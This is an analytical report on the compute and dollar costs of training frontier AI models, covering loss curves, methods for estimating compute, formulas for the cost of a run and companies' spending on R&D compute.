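The methods did change, and so would the constants. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient and the newer recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a 2025 model would need about 1/44 of the compute of a 2019 model to reach the same benchmark score. The gains could differ at the scale of a frontier model.

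The compute needed to reach similar performance can differ just as much between companies. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, an open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic used about half as much compute as was used to train GPT-3 (roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP), which implies about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's model.

Anthropic's curve also shows that a lower loss doesn't always mean a larger model. Opus 5.5 has a lower loss than Fable 5.1, which came out a month earlier, even though Opus is the smaller model line. Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 benefited from new pretraining methods that Fable 5.1 lacked.

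A developer can make a model's loss worse without making the finished product worse. 机器之心 reports several of Kaplan's examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or training for a goal other than predicting the next token. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity (another way of expressing loss) but could still be extremely capable.

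Within one company, however, the curve can support or weaken claims about which models share a base. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had only slightly lower loss than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. This fits SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. It also fits Epoch AI's view that GPT-4.5 had a larger pretraining run than GPT-5. It doesn't show which of those two models used more compute in total, because pretraining loss doesn't measure the compute used for reinforcement learning.

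### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

The exact multiple is uncertain, and Radar Digital reports METR's range as four to ten. METR also found that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index hadn't accelerated as much, so a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

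Better use of existing compute could explain much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes a METR commentator who thinks a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from compute efficiency, not more compute. A LessWrong user criticises METR in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) for leaving out a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. The company could then have applied those improvements in a few larger runs on compute it already had. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is long enough for a run of three to four months.

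Anthropic's curve lends some support to this explanation. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. Between Mythos Preview and the strongest unreleased model, from November, it fell by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. That is a much smaller change than OpenAI's sevenfold one, although 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026. If a general breakthrough in pretraining had caused all of OpenAI's acceleration, Anthropic would probably have seen a similar jump, unless OpenAI had kept the breakthrough to itself.

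The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. The test sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and consists of code. Newer models train more heavily on code, which could improve their scores. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested whether the use of code mattered, using 19 open reasoning models. Losses on code, web text and other material correlated strongly, and the choice of data made little difference to his results. The use of code is therefore probably not the main reason for the curve's shape, though OpenAI's training data could differ from that of the open models.

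Compute figures would help separate these explanations, but the estimates for OpenAI's models are too uncertain. GPT-6 Astra took about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4.5 if the benchmark estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, but only two to seven times as much if the hardware estimate is right. A 15-fold increase could account for much of the fall in loss, while with a smaller increase better methods would have to account for more of it.

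### Which methods the disclosures test

Anthropic's announcement tests Nesov's estimate, which combined serving costs, hardware and assumptions about training. If the announcement covers Opus 4.x, the estimate was at least three times too high. The announcement doesn't directly test Epoch AI's usual methods, which are better checked against the more detailed disclosures from Meta and DeepSeek.

The match between the estimated and disclosed compute for Llama 3.1 405B is only weak evidence that counting operations is accurate, because Meta probably used the same formula. DeepSeek-V3 is a harder test. A hardware-based estimate of its compute is about right using the chips' 16-bit peak speed, but too high using their 8-bit peak speed. Nesov's first guess for Opus 4.x also assumed 8-bit training.

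The best test of estimating compute from benchmark scores is still Epoch AI's own, in which five of seven estimates were too high. Ivanov's results suggest that this error will grow if the reference models are old. Among the open models he studied, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year even when pretraining loss stayed the same, about half as fast as the best open models' scores were rising.

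Most of the known errors have therefore been overestimates, but Anthropic's announcement gave an upper bound, "less than 10²⁶" FLOP, which can show that an estimate is too high but not that one is too low. It would not reveal the error in a guess of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that took 8 × 10²⁵. The pattern also may not hold for other companies, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Outsiders' overestimates of Claude are not enough reason to lower the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

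## What one final training run costs

Anyone who has a compute figure for a model can turn it into dollars. Dividing the FLOP by the speed the chips actually reach gives the chip-hours, and multiplying those by an hourly price gives the cost:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP

An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 70 million chip-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November. At that price, the run costs about $207 million.

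Utilisation and price could both easily be different, so the table uses the typical utilisation range of 30% to 50% and two other H100 prices from the past fourteen months. The lower price, $1.70, was for a one-year contract in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The higher price, $4.50, is what the cloud company Nebius has charged since October 2026 for chips rented without a commitment, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

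| Price per hour | 50% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | $95 million | $119 million | $159 million |
| $2.95 | $166 million | $207 million | $276 million |
| $4.50 | $253 million | $316 million | $421 million |

The highest cost is 4.4 times the lowest. Price accounts for a factor of 2.6 and utilisation for a factor of 1.7. Denain and Wu used the same formula for two Chinese companies, but assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3.00. Under those assumptions, this run would cost $120 million to $560 million, and utilisation would matter slightly more than price.

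Outsiders rarely know what a developer pays. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals averaged about $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The figures come from different samples, but advertised prices can be expected to be higher than completed ones. SemiAnalysis explains that most rentals are contracts of six months or more, which buyers and sellers negotiate privately, and that posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved. Leading AI companies mostly sign for four or five years and take tens of thousands of chips at once, so list prices are a poor guide to what they pay.

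The cost also depends on the type of chip. The newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit formats, but in late November it cost 3.2 times as much to rent. At 40% utilisation, the same run would cost $294 million on B200s. This fits SemiAnalysis's observation that H100s can still be the best value for training, while large systems of newer chips are better for serving big models to users.

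### One run, three price tags

One way to price a training run is by the cost of renting the chips. A company that owns its chips can instead add the value they lose during the run to the cost of electricity, or count the full purchase price of the cluster. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares all three methods.

For the second method, they assumed that better chips make existing ones less valuable at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. The cost of the run, before electricity, is approximately

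value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.322,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.322 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10.

The purchase price has to cover the whole machine. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) uses $33,000 for an H100 and adds 30% for the rest of the machine, for a total of $42,900. By the formula above, a new H100 at that price loses about $1.58 of value an hour, or $111 million over 70 million chip-hours. Power adds $7 million if each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about one kilowatt on average and electricity costs $100 a megawatt-hour.

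To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 29,000 chips, which would cost $1.3 billion to buy.

| Method | What it covers | Cost of the 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Written-down hardware and electricity | Value the cluster loses during the run, plus power | $118 million |
| Rental | Everything the cloud company charges for | $207 million |
| Purchase | The whole cluster, bought new | $1.3 billion |

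Rent is higher than the written-down cost because it also covers the building, the cloud company's staff and its profit. The purchase price is far higher because the cluster still has more than 90% of its value when the run ends, and the owner can use it for something else. A 200-day run would need half as many chips, which would halve the purchase price but hardly change the other two costs.

The written-down cost is the best measure of what a run uses up, but the purchase price is more relevant to whether a newcomer could afford to compete. Malagon and colleagues therefore use the purchase price to assess whether Brazil or Mexico could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. They conclude that it would cost $8 million to $14 million with H100s, nearly all for hardware. But they assume that the chips reach 55% of their 8-bit peak, whereas DeepSeek reached about 17%. At DeepSeek's actual speed,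 a 90-day run would need around 1,100 H100s and cost about $49 million before import duty. That is just below the $52 million they treat as affordable, and Brazil's 16% duty would raise it above that limit.

Writing chips down at a steady rate has looked less realistic in 2026. The H100 came out in 2022 and by this method should have lost about 70% of its value, but demand for it has been rising. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the H100's rental price on one trading platform rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September. If a chip holds its value, training on it costs the owner less in depreciation. But the owner gives up the rent someone else would have paid, so in a shortage the rental price may be closer to the owner's true cost than depreciation is.

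### How costs grew up to 2023

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by compute when it came out. They collected 52 purchase prices and 90 cloud rental prices for hardware. They found that the cost of the final run, counting hardware depreciation and electricity, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. By either method, spending grew more slowly than compute because each dollar bought more computation over time.

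The study's most expensive model was GPT-4, at an estimated $40 million for electricity and the value its hardware lost during training. Buying that hardware would have cost $800 million. The leaked details of GPT-4's training give nearly the same figures. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying by 1.66 to include the server and by 1.23 to include the network gives about $30,600 per chip, or $770 million for 25,000 chips. By the time training began in 2022, the chips had been available for almost two years, and each was worth about $17,400. They lost another $37 million in value over 57 million chip-hours of training, and electricity would have added roughly $3 million.

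By this method, Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost $30 million, less than GPT-4, although Epoch AI estimates that it took more than twice as much compute. The difference comes from Google's chips, called TPUs. Google doesn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what each one costs the company. Their estimates for the TPUv4 were $2,200 based on manufacturing costs and $12,100 based on the price of an equivalent Nvidia chip, and they used a value in between, about $5,200. Leaving out models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate of training costs to about threefold a year.

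On average, 44% of the cost of a final run went to the AI chips themselves, 29% to the rest of the servers, 17% to the network between them and 9% to electricity. For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole development process, including experiments and research staff:

| Part of development cost | Share, across the four models |
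|---|---|
| Hardware | 47–64% |
| Research staff, including shares in the company | 29–49% |
| Electricity | 2–6% |

The staff share of the cost is the least certain. For most of the models, the estimate is based on the assumption that a typical contributor listed in the model's paper spent 20% of their time on the project, and on a median annual cost of $330,000 for a full-time employee. Gemini had the highest staff share, partly because its report lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4.

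Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against only two models, both open. The final run of OPT-175B cost $1.98 million, judging by Meta's logbook. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the written-down method $0.7 million. BLOOM's final run probably cost about $1.2 million; the rental estimate was too high and the written-down estimate too low. Cottier and colleagues say their written-down estimates are usually no more than three or four times too high or too low when a model was trained on GPUs, or five times when it was trained on TPUs.

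### The latest estimates

Epoch AI still uses the written-down method for the costs in its database, which are in 2023 dollars. The table shows some of these costs as of December 2026, along with the cost per 10²⁵ FLOP, calculated from each run's cost and compute.

| Model | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Cost | Cost per 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | $65 million |
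| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $19 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | $6 million |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | $8 million | $5 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | $13 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | $10 million |

The cost estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is the easiest to check, because Meta published its chip-hours. Dividing $50 million by 30.84 million chip-hours gives $1.62 an hour, close to the combined $1.68 for depreciation and power in the example above. The estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is much less reliable, because it is based on a compute estimate derived from benchmark scores.

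Grok 4 has the highest cost in Epoch AI's table. Its cost was well above the trend of 2.4-fold growth a year, which would have taken the largest run from $40 million for GPT-4 to about $305 million by Grok 4's release in July 2025. Poleg charts the record cost from the same database in *The price of the frontier* and finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. But the table has no cost for GPT-4.5, Grok 3 or any version of Claude, so the true record may be higher.

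The table has no cost for GPT-6 Astra either. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $940 million. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues predicted a similar cost, about $1 billion, for the largest run by the start of 2027. At the late-November rental price for B200s, Astra's run would cost $2.8 billion, but OpenAI is very unlikely to have paid a short-term market rate for 100,000 chips.

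### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost is the $5.576 million reported for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.788 million GPU-hours it used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the total into $5.328 million for pretraining, $238,000 for lengthening the context and $10,000 for post-training. DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster, so the total is what renting the same chips might have cost, not what DeepSeek paid. At the $42,900 per chip used above, buying 2,048 of them would have cost about $88 million.

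DeepSeek's number of GPU-hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from the model's size and data that training should have taken about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour. At the H100's hourly price in late November 2026, DeepSeek's own hours would cost $8.2 million.

Other open models have training costs of the same order of magnitude. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 1.376 million H100-hours and about $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, a dense model with 32 billion parameters, which is also $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek-V3 cost twice as much to train as Olmo 3.1 and took 2.8 times as much compute by the 6ND rule.

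DeepSeek-V3's cost also looks less extraordinary next to GPT-4's. It was about a seventh of GPT-4's $40 million, but DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of the compute. Most of the saving therefore came from needing less compute, rather than from paying unusually little for it. However, the GPT-4 figure is based on the depreciation of its hardware. At rental prices, GPT-4 might have cost twice as much.

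The $5.6 million covers only what DeepSeek calls the "official training" of V3. DeepSeek says the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes.) The figure also excludes salaries and, almost certainly, the cost of training the R1 reasoning models, whose abilities DeepSeek distilled into V3 during the $10,000 post-training stage.

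## How earlier runs and experiments add to the total

The research that DeepSeek left out of its $5.6 million figure may have cost several times as much as the official training run. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took about 10% to 23% of spending on research and development compute at three other companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, failed runs and models that the companies never released.

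### What comes before a released model

The smallest experiments train tiny models to compare datasets, designs and training settings. The largest test models that Meta used to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B took 10²² FLOP each, so even a hundred of them would have added less than 3% to the compute of the final run.

Many improvements need more compute than that. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. Among those that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so developing one such improvement now takes less compute relative to a final run, though companies may respond by testing more ideas.

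A method that works in a tiny model can fail in a large one, so developers also make medium-sized trial runs, often called derisking runs. Ten trials that each use a tenth of the final run's compute together use as much as the final run.

A full-size run can fail, for example because the loss stops falling, or it can finish and produce a model that isn't good enough to sell. Some unreleased models are just awaiting release. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published loss curves that include an unreleased model with a lower loss than any of the company's released models.

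The compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to classify. Denain and Wu count it as part of the work before the final run, while the European Commission counts it towards the model's own training compute unless the data is public.

An invented example shows how the total can build up. The sizes are fractions of the final run's compute.

| Work | Size of each | Number | Total, in final runs |
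|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | 1/10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Medium-sized experiments | 1/100 | 100 | 1 |
| Large trial runs | 1/10 | 10 | 1 |
| Full-size run, stopped halfway | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unreleased model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthetic data | | | 1 |
| Final run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 |

This developer used six times the compute of its final run, although only one full-size run failed.

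### A cost model for repeated runs

Suppose each full-size attempt costs F and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The developer always pays for the first attempt. It pays for a second with probability 1 − p, for a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on, so the expected number of attempts is

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

If the developer also spends E on experiments, its expected spending is

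F/p + E.

In the table, F is $200 million, about the cost of renting H100s for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and E is $300 million, an invented figure.

| Chance of success | Expected attempts | Full-size runs | With experiments | Chance of needing more than two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | $222 million | $522 million | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | $400 million | $700 million | 25% |
| 0.25 | 4 | $800 million | $1.1 billion | 56% |

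The formula probably overstates the cost of failure, because it charges the full price for every failed attempt. Developers can watch the loss during a run, compare it with the curve they predicted from smaller models, and stop if it goes wrong. If they stop failed runs after a fraction s of the full cost, expected spending is

F + sF(1 − p)/p + E,

where (1 − p)/p is the expected number of failures. With p at 0.25 and failed runs stopped a quarter of the way through, the full-size runs cost $350 million instead of $800 million.

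Hardware failures add even less to the total. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model that lets the run resume from that point after a crash. Interruptions to Llama 3.1 405B's training came about every 2.8 hours, so the run could not have finished without checkpoints.

A developer can still get some value from a finished model that disappoints by training it further, using it to generate data, or distilling it into a smaller model. Any spending this saves elsewhere reduces the net cost of the failure.

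The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can make it underestimate the number needed. Suppose half of all designs succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average chance of success is 50%, so the formula gives an average of two attempts. But a developer that picked a design at random and kept repeating it would need 5.6 attempts on average, because the bad designs take an average of ten. Learning from failures reduces the number of attempts. If the first attempt has a 50% chance of success and each later one has an 80% chance, the average is 1.6.

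E and p also depend on each other, since good experiments make the full-size run more likely to succeed. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 saves $400 million in the example, so experiments that achieve this are worth up to that much. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 saves another $178 million, and from 0.9 to 1 only $22 million. For a final run that costs $1 billion, each of these savings is five times as large. The savings are smaller if the developer can stop failed runs early. If failed runs stop a quarter of the way through, raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 saves $100 million instead of $400 million.

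Companies would run experiments even if every full-size run were certain to succeed, because experiments also lead to better models and cheaper training. The formula doesn't include either benefit.

### What three companies spent

When MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, they revealed how much they had spent on compute for R&D. They had also published most of their models. In March, Denain and Wu used Epoch AI's compute estimates to work out what the companies' final training runs would have cost at rental prices, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

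| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Release dates of models counted | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs | about $480 million | about $32 million | about $27 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
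| R&D compute ÷ final runs | 10.4 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

The release periods start and end three months after the spending periods, because companies pay for training before they release a model. A final run includes pretraining and post-training. If a company released a base model and a fine-tuned version, Denain and Wu counted the base model's training only once.

OpenAI's $5 billion is less certain than the other two totals. It comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion as one year's share of research compute costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took "multiple years" to mean two, which put 2024 research spending at $2 billion. If the period was three years, the R&D total would be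 $6 billion and the share for final runs would drop to 8%. Epoch AI combined research and training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of OpenAI's final-run spending. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges imply that it trained on about 63,000 H100s for 122 days, or 185 million chip-hours. At about $2.12 per chip-hour, the middle of Epoch's price range of $1.50 to $3, the run would cost roughly $390 million. If the errors in the number of chips, the length of the run and the price are independent, an 80% range is about $200 million to $750 million. GPT-4.5's final run would then account for between 4% and 15% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

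The size of OpenAI's chip fleet provides a check that doesn't depend on the rental price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If the fleet grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 214,000 over 2024 and provided 1.9 billion chip-hours. GPT-4.5 would have used about 10% of them. If OpenAI split chip time between R&D and users the same way it split spending, the run took about 13% of the R&D time. That is higher than the 8% from the dollar figures, but still a small share.

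### Why a multiplier of ten doesn't mean nine failed runs

Ten runs the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken 1.85 billion chip-hours, almost everything OpenAI's fleet could provide in 2024, leaving almost nothing for ChatGPT's users or smaller experiments. OpenAI's multiplier of 10 is therefore unlikely to mean that nine runs failed for every one that succeeded, which is what the cost model would imply if OpenAI had spent nothing on experiments and p were 0.1.

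The multiplier also depends on which models a company releases. If OpenAI had shelved GPT-4.5, the model's cost would have moved from final runs to other R&D, and the share for final runs would have dropped from 9.6% to about 2%. Meta announced a large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in 2025 but hasn't released it, so by this method all the compute Meta spent on it would count as other R&D. If OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, as gw suggests, some of its large runs probably gave disappointing results, but we can't tell how many from the spending totals.

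Fast growth creates another problem, because much of a year's research is for models that the company will train later. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. Suppose a company spends $500 million on final runs this year and $4.5 billion on other R&D, and the experiments behind those runs took place a year earlier, when spending was a third as high. Those experiments cost $1.5 billion, so developing this year's models cost $2 billion in all, or four times the cost of the final runs. Dividing this year's total R&D spending by the cost of this year's final runs would still give ten. The three-month shift in the study covers the delay between training and release, which is probably shorter than the delay between an experiment and the run that uses its results.

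For these reasons, the multipliers are a poor way to estimate the full cost of any one model. They would turn DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million into a total of $25 million to $58 million, and the actual total could be outside that range.

### How uncertain the shares are

Denain and Wu estimate that final runs take 12.2% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The estimate leaves out the company's Hailuo video models. MiniMax is the only company for whose share they give a range.

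They made this second calculation because the training compute of one video model, Hailuo 02, is especially uncertain. They estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models. They say that Hailuo 02 made up about 40% of MiniMax's training compute in 2025. But $18 million is 56% of the $32 million that the 22.6% share implies, so the published figures are not quite consistent.

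The 12.2% figure is probably too low. The calculation leaves out the video models' final runs but still counts the research behind them in the total, because MiniMax didn't report that research separately.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the rental price and utilisation. Denain and Wu drew random values for both 50,000 times, each time applying the same pair to every model, because both depend largely on market conditions at the time. Errors therefore don't average out across models. The assumed ranges alone make a share uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, which would put Z.ai's share between roughly 6% and 25%. Z.ai's true share may be lower than the central estimate, because its R&D total covers compute it bought from other companies but not research on its own hardware.

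All these shares are in dollars, and the shares of FLOP are probably higher. Chips sit idle more during experiments, while researchers fix errors or prepare the next test, so each dollar buys fewer useful operations. The table shows the effect if average chip utilisation in other R&D is half that in final runs.

| Company | Final runs' share of spending | Final runs' share of FLOP | Total FLOP ÷ final runs |
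|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 18% | 5.7 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 37% | 2.7 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22% | 4.6 |

Multiplying GPT-4.5's training compute by ten would therefore probably overstate how many operations OpenAI performed for R&D that year. The gap between dollars and FLOP may be smaller for newer models, because reinforcement learning, which also has low utilisation, now takes up more of the final run.

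### How companies divide their compute

OpenAI's spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to reports in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). R&D's share fell from about 74% to about half as serving users took a larger share, but R&D spending still rose from $5 billion to about $8 billion.

Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, and most of the 2025 spending went to research and training. Epoch AI also cites projections from December 2025 that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies costs of about $9.7 billion, of which compute was about 70% and staff and everything else about 30%. For earlier models, Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff alone made up at least about 30% of the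 cost.

More recent figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to R&D, and less than a third to serving customers. Spending on compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to You, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

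These totals help make sense of Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Renting the compute for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $207 million. If more than half of the $8.9 billion went to R&D, that is less than 5% of the company's R&D compute spending for six months. Anthropic trained several models, some of them probably above 10²⁶ FLOP, so its final runs together took a larger share. But even if every run had stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, the company could still have needed a very large amount of compute.

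The same is true of the other leading developers. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power each one used at the end of 2025, expressed as the number of H100s with the same 8-bit speed. The last column shows how long each developer's whole fleet would take to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a 16-bit format at 40% utilisation.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
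|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.8 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.5 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.9 days |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4.8 days |

No company could train a model this way, because its chips are spread over many sites and many of those chips are serving users. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain, since outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other work, such as recommending advertisements.

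By this measure, GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken OpenAI's entire end-of-2025 fleet 16 days. If half the fleet was available for R&D, the run would have taken 32 days, or about 9% of a year. The fleet has probably grown since then, so the true share may be lower. OpenAI's largest known run is therefore compatible with the 2024 pattern, in which final runs took about a tenth of R&D compute spending.

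In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things that AI companies should measure for the public. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the company's first figures. In one week of July, safety research took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D, or about 12% if the total includes only R&D performed with AI. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the compute for running safety classifiers. It also notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

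These figures separate safety research from other R&D, so they can't show how much compute went to final runs. A single week may also be unrepresentative. If a large training run was under way, safety's share would be smaller than usual.

Running AI agents takes R&D compute even when they are writing code or planning an experiment rather than training a model, and this use was probably much smaller in 2024. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and it analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents from that month. As AI does more of the research, final runs could become a smaller share of R&D compute even if the number of experiments and failed runs doesn't increase.

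### Whether followers can skip the exploration

If most R&D compute goes to finding out what works, a company that learns the answers from its competitors should need much less of it. In the cost model, it would start with a higher p and need a smaller E. Denain and Wu mention several ways this can happen. Ideas spread through papers and rumours, and companies can study a competitor's model or train on its outputs. Sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible.

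They reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share of 12.3% is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is also close to OpenAI's if its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

The share of R&D compute spending that goes to final runs isn't a very good test of how much exploration a follower avoids. Suppose a leader spends $4.5 billion on exploration and $500 million on final runs, which is 10% of the total. A follower that avoids nine-tenths of the exploration and trains models that cost a tenth as much would spend $450 million and $50 million. It would spend $4.5 billion less than the leader, but final runs would still be 10% of its total.

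The totals differ much more than the shares do. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was about 35 times MiniMax's and 23 times Z.ai's. A company can therefore develop commercial models on a far smaller budget, but these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from copying. MiniMax and Z.ai were further from the frontier, and part of their spending came later, when training was cheaper. On Epoch AI's estimates, a dollar of training becomes about four times as effective each year, so training an equally good model a year later would take about a quarter of the money. Some of that gain comes from methods that other companies have published, so it already includes part of the benefit of building on their work.

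The evidence of copying is more direct for MiniMax. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Even at 10,000 tokens each, these would total 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Data on that scale can't replace pretraining, but it could save a company much of the work of finding good post-training data. The evidence for Z.ai is very weak. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have learned this from AI-generated text on the web.

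Open models let a follower save even more compute. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, so it did not have to pretrain a large model from scratch or repeat Moonshot's experiments. Cursor's additional training still probably took more compute than training Kimi K2.5 did.

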